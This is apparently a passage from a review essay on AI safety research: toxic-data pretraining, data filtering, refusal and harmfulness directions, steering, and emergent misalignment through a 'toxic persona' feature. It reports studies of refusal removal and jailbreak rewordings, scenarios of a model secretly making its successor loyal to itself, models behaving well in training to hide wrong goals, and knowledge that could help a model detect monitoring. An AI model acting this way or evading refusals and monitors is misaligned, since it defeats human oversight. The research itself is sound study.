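The value is 0 if the feature's direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies on the same line as another. The formula drops the sign because opposite directions are just as entangled, since pushing a state away from one feature pushes it toward the other. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the toxic direction was (0.6, 0.8) and the sport direction was (1, 0). Their product is 0.6, so removing a toxic position of 2.0 also took 0.6 × 2.0 = 1.2 away from sport.

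Some entanglement is unavoidable when a model has more features than dimensions. For N features in M dimensions, the most entangled feature must have a value of at least:

√[(N − M) / ((N − 1) × M)]

With 12 features in four dimensions, this is √(8/44), or about 0.43. Li and colleagues use it as the minimum for the average entanglement in their first experiment. It is slightly too low, because reaching it would require 12 lines that all meet at the same angle, and four-dimensional space allows only six. There is an arrangement that gives every feature a value of 0.5.

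In a toy experiment, Li and colleagues trained a tiny language model on sequences from three artificial sources. Each was a cyclic Markov chain, a random process that moves among four symbols according to fixed probabilities. The sources had four features each, 12 in all, but the model had only four dimensions to represent them. They made one source rarer than the others, by varying amounts, and trained the model ten times for each mixture.

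The features of the rare source were more entangled than the others. As its share of the data grew, their entanglement dropped sharply toward the other features' average of around 0.8, which was still far higher than it had to be. By analogy, a model trained on carefully filtered text might represent toxicity in a way that overlaps with more common concepts. Real models have many more dimensions and features than the toy model, so this result is only a reason to check whether the same thing happens in them.

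For the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. They trained every version on the same amount of C4, a filtered collection of web text. They then added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive discussion, so that toxic text made up between 0% and 25% of the data, in steps of five percentage points. They trained each version twice, with different random seeds.

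Li and colleagues then trained probes on 8,960 short texts that people had rated for toxicity, with one probe for each attention head (a component that gathers information from earlier tokens). Probes on the 25% model were about one percentage point more accurate on average than those on the clean model. More importantly for steering, the 25% model had more heads with very accurate probes. They also listed the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxic direction. About 11 were toxic words in the 25% model, compared with 6 in the clean one.

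They steered by shifting the activations of 30 heads away from toxicity at three strengths. They generated text from 3,000 prompts in RealToxicityPrompts and 3,000 in ToxiGen, which contains harmless and hateful statements about 13 demographic groups. The table compares the clean model with the 10% model, which did best under steering. Toxicity is Perspective API's score from 0 to 100. Loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text. It is the logarithm of perplexity, so an increase of 0.1 raises perplexity by about 10%.

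| Model | Treatment | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Instruction | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic | Instruction | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
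| 10% toxic | Weak steering | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic | Medium steering | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% toxic | Strong steering | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 10% model is more toxic than the clean model, but it is less toxic at every steering strength. On ToxiGen, weak steering lowers its toxicity to 16.25, compared with 36.30 for the clean model. With more than 10% 4chan text, toxicity under steering rises again but stays below the clean model's.

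The rows for equal strength aren't quite a fair comparison, because the same strength does more damage to the 10% model. Strong steering raises its loss to 3.23, nearly doubling its original perplexity. It is fairer to compare the models when steering has reduced their fluency equally, and the 10% model still has a large advantage on ToxiGen. At a loss of 2.65, interpolating between the clean model's results gives a ToxiGen score of about 35, against 16 for the 10% model. At 2.85, the scores are about 21 and 8.

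On RealToxicityPrompts, the 10% model's advantage largely disappears. At a loss of 2.65, the clean model would score about 24, compared with 20 for the 10% model. At a loss of 2.85, it would score about 15, compared with 14. One possible reason is that Li and colleagues trained their main probes on ToxiGen texts, so the steering may work best on that collection.

The evidence for including toxic data is stronger with other treatments. With a written instruction to be respectful, both models had a loss of 2.62, and the 10% model was less toxic on both collections. The difference was clearest with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a finished model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. After DPO, the clean model scored 38.86 on ToxiGen and 29.67 on RealToxicityPrompts, hardly better than before. The 10% model scored 27.45 and 13.02, with almost the same loss. Ordinary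 fine-tuning on good answers gave the 10% model a much smaller advantage of about two points on each collection.

So training on toxic text seems to have made these models easier to improve, and not only by steering. But the models were small and trained on at most 25.7 billion tokens, while current large models train on trillions. Two seeds are also too few to show how much the results vary by chance. The models with more 4chan text trained on more text in total, since the amount of clean text stayed the same. That extra training didn't make the 10% model better at predicting ordinary text, so it is unlikely to explain the whole effect. 4chan is also an extreme source, so the experiment doesn't establish that an ordinary unfiltered web collection contains enough toxic text to bring the same benefit.

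### Explaining harm instead of showing it

Developers can also teach a model about harm by including text that discusses it in its training data. Maini and colleagues compared the two approaches. They scored web text for harm from 0 to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of that text. The table shows how often each model fulfilled harmful requests after ordinary safety training followed by fine-tuning on school mathematics.

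| Training text | Harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text (score 0) | 43.8% |
| With rewritten harmful text added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education added as well | 20.0% |

For the rewritten text, a language model took passages scored 1 to 3 and explained the harm in them. In one example, it turned the web page for a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota into a conversation in which a parent explains the picture and the history of racism to a child. The most harmful passages, scored 4 and 5, became dialogues in which an assistant declines a request and says why. The moral education articles are based on those dialogues.

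Maini and colleagues say the rise from 38.8% to 43.8% happened because the model never saw unsafe patterns and so never learned to respond to them. This is plausible, but five points is a modest difference between two training runs. Keeping only the safest text also removes a lot of harmless information, including much of what people write about wars and crimes. The fall from 43.8% to 20.0% is much larger, and none of the three additions that produced it is harmful text in its original form.

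Safety training at first hid the differences between models pretrained on different text, so these were visible only before safety training and after the mathematics fine-tuning. Before safety training, a standard model completed 44% of harmful prompts, while a model with the full set of measures completed 11%.

In a follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied when to introduce this material. They trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens, beginning with safe text only. They introduced the rewritten text and refusals, with or without harm tags, at the start, after 20% or 60% of training, or never.

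With ordinary text generation, the safest models before any fine-tuning were those whose training introduced the material at the 20% or 60% point. The model trained without it was the least safe, which agrees with Maini and colleagues' result for the safest text. After fine-tuning on mathematics, introducing the material at around 20% gave the best protection.

Safe Beam Search, which steers by the harm tag, worked best when the tags were there from the start of training. Linear probes on the final layer also separated safe from harmful text most cleanly in those models. Introducing tags at the start is therefore best for steering by the model's own signal, while introducing them somewhat later is best for the model's behaviour without steering. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may learn only shallow rules about safety if they are introduced before it has learned much about language,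 but they didn't test this.

Models that start early also see more safety material in total, which alone could explain the better steering. The amount of material can't explain why models that started later gave safer ordinary output, since they had seen less of it. Starting early didn't obviously reduce general ability. Models with the material from the start averaged 37.2% on seven standard tests, compared with 36.1% for models without it.

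A model can be exposed to harmful text itself or to text that explains why something is harmful. Brack and colleagues' phrase "descriptions of inappropriate content" could mean either. Li and colleagues added abusive text to the training data without any comment on what was wrong with it, while Maini and colleagues added explanations of why something is harmful and examples of how to respond. The results indicate that a model is poorly prepared if its training data never mentions harm, but they don't show that it needs to see the harmful text itself. To find out, a researcher would have to train four models: one with harmful examples, one with explanations, one with both and one with neither.

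In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) came close to that design for a different kind of harm. They studied whether training a language model on text about AI systems lying or seizing power makes it more likely to choose such actions itself. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on four versions of the data, then gave them scenarios with one acceptable option and one "misaligned" option, meaning one contrary to what the developers and users intend. In one scenario, a model designing its successor must choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' stated goals or secretly loyal to the model's own goals.

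The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned option. The second column gives results for the scenarios that Tice and colleagues wrote the added documents around. The third gives results for scenarios drawn from textbooks, for which they wrote no documents.

| Training text | Scenarios covered by the documents | Scenarios not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
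| Unfiltered, with documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, with documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Here filtering helped, which goes against the idea that ignorance makes a model less safe. Adding good examples helped far more, although they made up only about 1% of the text. Many of these examples show an AI system considering a harmful action and explain why it chose the alternative, so they are closer to Maini and colleagues' explanations than to praise for well-behaved AI. When Tice and colleagues combined filtering with the good examples, the model did about as well as with the good examples alone. Ordinary text about misbehaving AI therefore did some harm, but it made little difference when the model was also trained on the good examples.

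All four models then went through the same training to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, while the model with good examples chose it 9% of the time. The model with the added bad examples was less misaligned than the unfiltered one, much as one would expect from Li and colleagues' results. But the order of training mattered again. In some versions where Tice and colleagues inserted the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, the harm persisted through the later training.

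A model picking at random would choose the misaligned option half the time, so the 45% and 51% in the table are close to chance. The tests are also simple, because picking an answer is easier than behaving well over a long task, which models of this size can't do. But the good examples had a large effect even on scenarios they didn't cover, so the models probably hadn't just memorised the answers.

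### Knowledge and propensities

The case for filtering is strongest where the danger lies in facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text on biology that someone could misuse, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. They wanted to protect open models, which anyone can download and train further. A simple filter searched each document for listed terms. In one version, a small classifier then reviewed some of the flagged documents so that harmless biology could stay. The strictest filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training data, and filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

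O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on public questions about related but fairly harmless biology, as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. When the models had to judge each answer separately, the filtered ones did no better than chance. Their general knowledge didn't suffer. They also resisted relearning the material through as many as 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models could withstand when developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. Training on unrelated text quickly undid that kind of suppression but had no effect on the filtered models.

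Filtering the training data limits only what a model remembers. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models could use it as well as an unfiltered model could. Suppression after training helped in this case, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining it with filtering.

These findings seem to conflict with those of Li and Maini. O'Brien and colleagues retested models from Maini and colleagues' study and found that those trained on filtered text weren't consistently harder to corrupt by further training than those trained on unfiltered text. They conjecture that the results depend on what the developer is trying to prevent. A propensity, such as being abusive or going along with harmful requests, doesn't require precise information, and a model may have to understand it to avoid it. Knowledge, such as a scientific procedure, is precise and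 comes from a small number of documents, so the model can't reconstruct it if the developer removes them.

This is a sensible way to reconcile the studies, and it fits how toxic language works. People build insults from common words and attitudes, which a filter can't remove. But O'Brien and colleagues offered this explanation as speculation after comparing experiments that differ in model size, training data and tests. Nobody in these studies applied the same filter to a propensity and a piece of knowledge in the same model.

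The results of Tice and colleagues also fit the distinction between knowledge and propensity only partly. Choosing misaligned actions is a propensity, and filtering reduced it. They suggest adding good examples, putting natural accounts of misbehaviour in a better context, and removing selected material that could help a model misbehave, such as detailed discussion of how people monitor a model's reasoning. That discussion could help a model work out when someone is watching. It counts as knowledge in O'Brien and colleagues' sense, even though the worry is how the model would behave.

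Pictures are even harder to classify. If the conjecture holds for image generators, filtering should work well, because what a naked body looks like is a matter of fact. But the generators in *No Safe Dose* produced unsafe pictures even though their training data contained none. Perhaps a generator can combine what it learned from beach scenes and medical drawings to make such a picture, much as a language model can build an insult from ordinary words.

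### Can a model refuse what it doesn't know?

A filtered model might also be hard to control because it may not recognise a dangerous question about a subject removed from its training data, and may answer with confident nonsense. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and compared two ways of filtering. Document filtering drops every document that a classifier marks as medical. Token filtering keeps the document but either replaces the medical words and phrases with a placeholder or leaves them in without training the model to predict them.

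Hiding the tokens was very effective at removing the knowledge. Rathi and Radford estimate that the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods had a larger effect on larger models, which suggests that filtering will remain useful as models grow, at least for removing knowledge.

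To test refusals, the researchers trained the largest models to decline health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tried them on new questions of both kinds. The model with hidden tokens refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The model that could read medical words without learning to predict them did slightly worse than the unfiltered one. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions nearly as often as health questions.

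A model can therefore learn to refuse questions about a subject that was filtered out of its training data, provided the filtering is precise. Rathi and Radford's explanation is that the model only has to detect that a question is unlike anything it has learned about. Probes of the filtered model's representations could indeed tell medical text from other text almost as well as probes of an unfiltered model. But they had difficulty telling neurology from infectious disease, two subjects that the filter had removed together. A developer could probably teach such a model to refuse a whole field, but not to help with one part of it and refuse another.

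Recognising toxicity requires that finer kind of judgement. A model has seen the words of a hateful sentence in harmless contexts, so it can't rely on their being unfamiliar and has to recognise what they mean in combination. Rathi and Radford therefore see no contradiction between their results and those of Li and colleagues. Their account also offers a mechanism for the conjecture about knowledge and propensities, since a model can detect a subject missing from its training data more easily than a misuse of familiar words.

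### What developers do now

Most leading AI companies do some basic filtering of their training data for safety, according to Rathi and Radford. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues listed several developers that had publicly mentioned filtering out harmful content, and found that none had stated precisely what they removed, how they found it, how much there was or whether removing it worked. Outsiders can't tell from these statements whether a model has seen little harmful text or only somewhat less than usual.

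Developers of biology models are more open about filtering their training data, and their practice is consistent with the idea that filtering is suited to keeping knowledge out of a model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes filtering as the preferred safeguard in that field. The training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals and plants, and the data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excludes a large set of viral proteins.

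Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company filtered the pretraining text for Beam, an open general language model with 501 billion parameters. Reflection removed sexual and similarly explicit material, along with sensitive personal information. It says future filtering will include "tailored proactive detection for individual harms", so the filter for Beam was evidently a general one.

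Most of Beam's training on harm came after pretraining. Reflection wrote training examples for every kind of harm in its policy, including harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and conversations that had already gone wrong. The answers include reasoning about why a request is or isn't acceptable. Reflection trained for safety and alignment in a separate run, then merged the results into the final model. Such examples made up 1.6% of the data in the first stage of that run. In the next stage, which rewarded good answers, harmful safety tasks outnumbered harmless ones five to one.

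In Reflection's own tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. Reflection doesn't report results for a version trained without the filter, so we can't tell how much the filter contributed. But the training method is close to what the smaller experiments support, because the company removed some harmful material from pretraining and later taught the model about harm through examples that explain how to respond.

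## Does a model that recognises harm also avoid it?

Reflection trained Beam both to judge whether a request is harmful and to respond suitably. A model can have one of these abilities without the other. Schick and colleagues reasoned that a model that recognises an undesired trait should be able to avoid it. Even a model that is able to avoid the trait may still produce it.

Representing harm, using that representation while generating, and being disposed to avoid harm are different things. Suppose someone asks a language model to count the words in a threatening letter. A probe might show that the model represents the letter as a threat, but that representation has no effect on the correct count. If a screenwriter asks the model to write a threatening letter, the model uses its concept of a threat throughout to make the letter more menacing. A model disposed to avoid harm would tend to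 avoid it in many situations, including those where nobody had told it to.

Avoidance can also happen without recognition. A model that refuses to explain how to kill a frozen computer program is avoiding a word.

### The argument for alignment by default

Some researchers have hoped that AI systems that learn to recognise harm might also become disposed to avoid it. In *Alignment By Default*, John Wentworth (2020) argued that ordinary machine learning could produce an AI that pursues human values, though he put the chance at only about 10%. He was writing about much more powerful future systems and about human values as a whole, which are far broader than nudity or insults. But his argument and the argument for steering both rely on directing a model towards a concept it has already learned.

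The argument begins with the claim that a system that predicts human behaviour well must contain a model of human values somewhere, because what people do depends on what they value. That alone is of limited use, because the model may be impossible to locate. A simulation of every molecule in a group of people, for example, would contain everything about their values, but nobody could point to the part that encodes them.

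Wentworth's next premise is that neural networks encode values in a simpler way. Researchers had found networks in which a single neuron or direction responds to trees, without the networks being explicitly trained to represent trees that way. His explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of the information that matters at a distance. The exact position of each molecule in a trunk doesn't affect anything on the far side of a field, so a system that has to make predictions with limited computation keeps the summary and drops the rest. He thinks "human" is also a natural abstraction and that it includes human values, much as "tree" includes a branching pattern. He gave a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction end up with a simple encoding of human values.

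The last premise is that further training will point the system at this concept. Developers train on people's ratings, which are an imperfect stand-in for what people want, and a system that models the ratings exactly will also learn the raters' mistakes. But a system that already has a simple concept of human values can score well by using it. If the ratings are noisy enough, it may never discover that modelling the raters would score slightly better. The ratings therefore have to be accurate enough to single out human values but too noisy for the system to learn the raters' mistakes, and Wentworth concedes that no level of noise may meet both conditions. He gave this step a 10 to 20% chance if the system has the concept. Multiplying that by the 70% gives an overall chance of 7 to 14%.

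Most of his doubt is therefore about whether a system will be disposed to act on what it knows. The failure he most expected was that training would shape a system to look as if it was doing what people want.

Wentworth also considered a shortcut, in which researchers find how the network encodes human values and make that encoding the system's target. Finding a concept direction and steering with it is a small version of this. He thought it unlikely to be so simple for human values, partly because nobody knows what kind of object to look for.

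### Objections to the premises

A system that predicts text learns what people call harmful, which may differ from what is harmful. In a related example from *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020), an AI asks people to rank pictures of possible worlds. Some of these worlds contain a genocide, but people notice it only when the picture shows a news report about mass graves. The AI may conclude that people want mass killings kept out of the news.

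The gap between recognising harm and avoiding it depends on the type of harm. A remark is insulting largely because of how people react to it, and text records those reactions well. But the danger of a dose of medicine depends on the body, and people may have written many false things about it.

Wentworth mainly argues in that essay that it is hard even to say what the AI should aim at. People care about things they infer but never observe, such as whether strangers are happy and don't just look happy. If u is how good things are by a person's own values, the person can only estimate it, as E[u]. This estimate rises when the world improves, but also when the person stops hearing about what is wrong, so the AI should aim to increase u, not E[u]. But u is defined in terms of the person's own picture of the world, and the AI may have nothing that corresponds to parts of that picture, as in Wentworth's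 extreme example of someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts.

This difficulty is small for the harms that Brack and colleagues had in mind, because the picture alone contains everything needed to decide whether it shows a naked body. It is more serious when a language model gives advice, because the harm then depends on what happens to the person who follows it. It is also serious for a system that acts in the world on people's behalf.

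The best-known objection is to the last premise. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI, compared a clever AI with the wrong objective to a genie that knows what its master meant but doesn't care. An AI acts on the objective its developers gave it. If that objective is slightly wrong, the AI may understand exactly how it differs from what they intended, but this gives it no reason to act differently. The developers also can't simply tell the AI to adopt the right values once it is clever enough to work them out, because that instruction is itself an objective, and they have to get it right while the AI is still too limited to help.

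### The debate about GPT-4

Language models made this argument less hypothetical. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that MIRI researchers had described it as hard both to specify a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does and to make an AI pursue the outcomes that function rates highly. He argued that GPT-4 had come close to solving the first problem, because it usually gave sensible answers to moral questions and anyone could read them.

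Barnett's evidence included a 2017 talk in which Nate Soares of MIRI called a Mickey Mouse cartoon a fairly realistic depiction of AI. In the cartoon, Mickey orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room. Barnett didn't expect near-future AI systems to fail in that way. He also wrote that he was not arguing that GPT-4 cares about human values.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, replied that he had never doubted that a very capable AI could predict human judgements. He thinks the complexity of human values matters because it determines how much developers have to get into the AI's preferences. In his view, better predictions don't help with that, just as smoother ball bearings don't help someone build a perpetual-motion machine. Barnett answered that he had not attributed such doubts to Yudkowsky.

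Another critic compared asking GPT-4 what is good to phoning a stranger, which nobody considers progress on alignment. The comparison is weak because a stranger lacks the context and can't answer fast enough, whereas developers can build a language model into the system that makes the decision.

The more important disagreement was about what training can correct. MIRI's defenders argued that training removes false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions, but that wrong values need not make an AI perform worse. An AI with the wrong goal can predict the economy just as well, and can behave well during training because that serves its goal. Their opponents replied that developers decide what training penalises, and can penalise harmful behaviour as consistently as false predictions. Both points are correct but incomplete. Training acts on behaviour, so it can separate a good disposition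 from a bad one only where the two lead to different behaviour during training.

A year later, Barnett stood by his argument but regretted his careless wording. He restated it as a claim about behaviour, namely that language models usually do what the user meant and don't follow instructions to absurd extremes. This is evidence of more than recognition, but it doesn't show what causes the behaviour. The later essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* considers whether an AI with motives quite unlike ours might still be reliable enough. It is more hopeful about this than Yudkowsky and Soares are, but calls it extremely dangerous to depend on this with AI smarter than people.

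### Harmfulness and refusal inside the model

No experiment has measured whether a model cares. Researchers can test something narrower, which is whether a model's representation of harm controls its refusals.

Earlier work had found a refusal direction in language models. Adding it to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it stops the model from refusing harmful ones. Researchers often assumed that this direction was the model's concept of harm. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested this by reading the model's state at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after some formatting tokens that mark the end of the request. They had noticed that models refuse much less often when those formatting tokens are missing.

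They compared the model's mistakes with harmful requests it had refused and harmless requests it had answered, to see which group the mistakes resembled.

| Mistake | State at the end of the request | State at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a harmful request | Like other harmful requests | Like other answered requests |
| Refusing a harmless request | Like other harmless requests | Like other refused requests |

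The model's state at the end of the request reflects whether the request is harmful, and its state a few tokens later reflects whether the model will refuse. When the model made a mistake, the earlier state often correctly reflected whether the request was harmful.

The pattern could also arise if the model changed its judgement of harm between the two points. Zhao and colleagues therefore computed a direction at each point, one for harmfulness and one for refusal, and steered the model with each. Both directions made the model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't distinguish them. They then added a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, and the model had to reply "Certainly" or "No". Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while steering it along the refusal direction generally left the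 reply at "No".

The opposite results are good evidence that the directions differ, but weaker evidence that steering toward refusal leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged. "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal, so this steering would favour that reply however the model judged harm.

*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found a similar separation between perceived harm and compliance in reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. When the researchers reduced a model's tendency to comply, it replied that it could not assist, but when they reduced its perception of harm, it replied that the request was safe.

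Zhao and colleagues concluded that developers could use the harmfulness representation as a safeguard in its own right. They built a detector, Latent Guard, that classifies requests by the model's internal state. On harmful requests reworded to get past one model's refusals, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model built to classify such requests. Latent Guard also kept working after further training had taught the model to accept harmful requests, which suggests that such training can make a model less likely to refuse while leaving its ability to recognise harm largely intact.

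A later check makes the detector look less useful. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compares 38 ways of detecting harm at the same rate of false alarms, since any detector can catch more harm by raising more false alarms. The baseline is the model's own tendency to refuse. Every method that beat this baseline also tracked the decision to refuse, so none measured a judgement of harm entirely separate from refusal. For each of three models, Latent Guard and Llama Guard 3 also both missed between 366 and 568 reworded harmful requests that the model answered. Models may represent harm separately from refusal, but that representation seems to contain less unused knowledge of harm than the first results implied.

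### Recognising harm while writing it

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to the model's answers. They averaged the model's states over the first 32 tokens of each answer and computed one direction for harmful content and another for refusal. When a disguised request got past the model's refusals, the model's states often indicated that its answer was harmful, even if they had not indicated that the request was. The refusal signal also often rose, but too late to change the answer, so the model went on writing harmful content.

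A model can encode harmfulness and refusal separately in some layers but not in others. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions for the two concepts overlap most around layer 12 and become almost unrelated in the late layers.

Chua and colleagues then tried to supply the missing connection by training. For a harmful request, let a be the alignment of the model's state with the harmfulness direction and r its alignment with the refusal direction, each measured at the appropriate token. Their training adds a penalty:

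penalty = max(0, m − a) + max(0, m − r)

The number m is the target alignment for both a and r. If m is 0.5, for example, a model that recognises the harm (a = 0.6) but barely moves toward refusal (r = 0.1) gets a penalty of 0 + 0.4 = 0.4. Training can lower this penalty only by raising r. For a harmless request, the penalty is max(0, a) + max(0, r), which discourages both signals. A similar penalty applies to the model's answers, so that harm it recognises late can still lead to a refusal.

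After the training, attempts to get past refusals succeeded about a fifth as often on average in two models, and the models didn't refuse more harmless requests. This large drop doesn't show how much the connection between recognition and refusal contributed, because the training also rewarded the models for writing explicit refusals. The training formula also raises the recognition and refusal signals separately on the same inputs, so the two tend to appear together, but it doesn't make refusal depend on recognition.

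### A direction that reads well may steer badly

Steering a model along a direction that researchers can use to detect harm may not make its output less harmful, because the direction may track harm without affecting what the model generates.

Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026), in *Compositional Unalignment*, studied harm that arises only from the combination of the picture and text given to a vision-language model. In one case, the picture shows an open fire, and a user with freezing hands asks for the warmest spot to put them. A safe answer suggests a heater or a blanket.

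The researchers used nine standard methods to find directions that distinguish harmful combinations from harmless ones. The best direction had an AUC of 0.99, which means a randomly chosen harmful case scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 99% of the time. But when they removed these directions, the model either kept refusing or stopped producing coherent text. A direction they chose for its influence on refusal did change the model's behaviour.

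The result shows that near-perfect detection of harm does not guarantee control over the model's behaviour. Recognition may still play a part in these refusals, because a model may encode the same information in several places, so that removing one copy makes no difference.

In text models, the gap between reading and steering varies with the concept. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared the difference between averages with logistic regression, a standard way of training a linear probe. For deception and high-stakes situations, logistic regression was better for detection and the difference between averages was better for steering. The reverse was true for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. The best layer for steering was sometimes well before the best layer for detection. *Do Probing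 and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that probing and steering directions are more clearly separated for truthfulness and sentiment than for whether the model knows an answer. An operator therefore can't assume that the most accurate probe will give either the best or the worst steering.

The direction that controls refusal also seems to form late in a model's training. In an example from *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), removing the refusal direction of an instruction-trained Llama model stopped it from refusing. Removing the corresponding direction found in its base model made no difference. This is only one example, but it fits the idea that models learn what is harmful during pretraining and learn to avoid it in later training.

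### What refusal steering acts on

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced how a refusal direction takes effect inside three small language models. They computed the direction in the usual way, as a difference between average activations. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests.

The researchers compared the steered and unsteered models and estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the change. About 10% of the connections were enough to reproduce 85% of the effect, while a random set twice as large reproduced less than 10% of it. They also tried steering vectors from two kinds of training. These vectors pointed in rather different directions from the original vector, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42, but worked through largely the same connections. The models evidently contain a specific mechanism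 for refusing that quite different vectors can activate.

Part of that machinery is in the attention heads. Each head copies information, called values, from earlier tokens, and computes scores that determine how much it draws from each one. Steering works mainly by changing the values, rather than by making the heads draw more from harmful words. When Cheng and colleagues froze all the scores at their unsteered levels, steering lost only 8.83% of its effectiveness.

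They analysed only responses that steering had successfully changed, so their results don't explain why steering sometimes fails. The results still support the separation that Zhao and colleagues found, because steering can make a model refuse a request without first making it recognise the request as harmful.

### The toxic persona

A model's concept of harm may have too little influence on its behaviour, but it can also have the wrong kind of influence. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) studied an effect, discovered by other researchers, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as computer code with security flaws, may start to behave badly on unrelated subjects.

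Researchers at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 incorrect answers in areas such as health, law and car maintenance, then asked it 44 unrelated questions. After training on bad advice about cars, the model told someone who needed money quickly to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme or counterfeit money. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so it wasn't simply a loss of learned refusals.

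To find the cause, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features, as in SafeDIG. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activation had risen most after the bad training and steered the model with each one. The feature with the strongest effect was one that, in ordinary text, activated mainly on quotations from morally dubious characters, and they called it the "toxic persona" feature.

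Adding the toxic persona feature to the original GPT-4o made it misbehave like a comic-book villain, and subtracting the feature from the badly trained models suppressed their misbehaviour. The feature led to more illegal suggestions but not to more factual errors. The researchers could produce factual errors with a different feature, one for sarcasm.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, including villains. A villain is likely to give bad advice, so the model can easily fit examples of bad advice by strengthening that character. The villain's other habits then appear in its answers on other subjects too. The researchers found the same broad effect when they trained a reasoning model using only a numerical reward for wrong answers. Such a reward carries very little information, which also suggests that the training drew on something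 the model had already learned.

This is close to the mechanism in Wentworth's last premise, but with the concept of a villain in place of human values. It was easier for later training to use an existing concept than to teach the narrow task from nothing. That makes the mechanism more credible, but which concept gets used depends on the examples. The effect also works in the good direction, since about 120 examples of secure code removed almost all the misbehaviour that insecure code had caused in a model. The good examples that Tice and colleagues added to pretraining may have worked similarly, though the researchers didn't look for such a feature.

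The feature also gave early warning of misbehaviour. It rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the model still showed no misbehaviour on the 44 questions. Misbehaviour appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. Wang and colleagues caution that this was an easy case, because they already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for and the extra training was short.

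Good examples can suppress misbehaviour without deleting the concept behind it. In 2024, Andrew Lee and colleagues found that preference training made a language model less toxic by bypassing the mechanism that produced toxic text. The mechanism itself remained in place, so the model still had the means to produce such text.

### The link that steering supplies

An operator can steer a model away from harm even if the model has no disposition to avoid it. In guidance for image generators, the difference e(harm) − e(none) encodes what the model has learned about violence, but not a preference against it. The operator can subtract this difference to steer images away from violence or add it to steer them toward violence, as happened when Poppi and colleagues reversed their safety direction.

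A model's knowledge of harm can improve while its disposition to avoid harm gets worse. Training on 4chan posts made Li and colleagues' models more inclined to produce toxic text, but it also gave them a concept of toxicity that was easier to use for steering their output.

Steering achieves less than Wentworth hoped for, but it avoids much of the dispute about whether AI cares. The model must have learned the concept well enough, and the direction used must influence the output as well as reveal what the model represents, but the model doesn't have to prefer harmless output. The operator supplies that preference, so it applies only to the concepts the operator has chosen and only while steering is switched on. Training such as Chua and colleagues' builds the connection between recognising harm and avoiding it into the model's weights so that it works without an operator, but developers then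 have to retrain the model to change what counts as harm.

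## Whose view of harm does the model learn?

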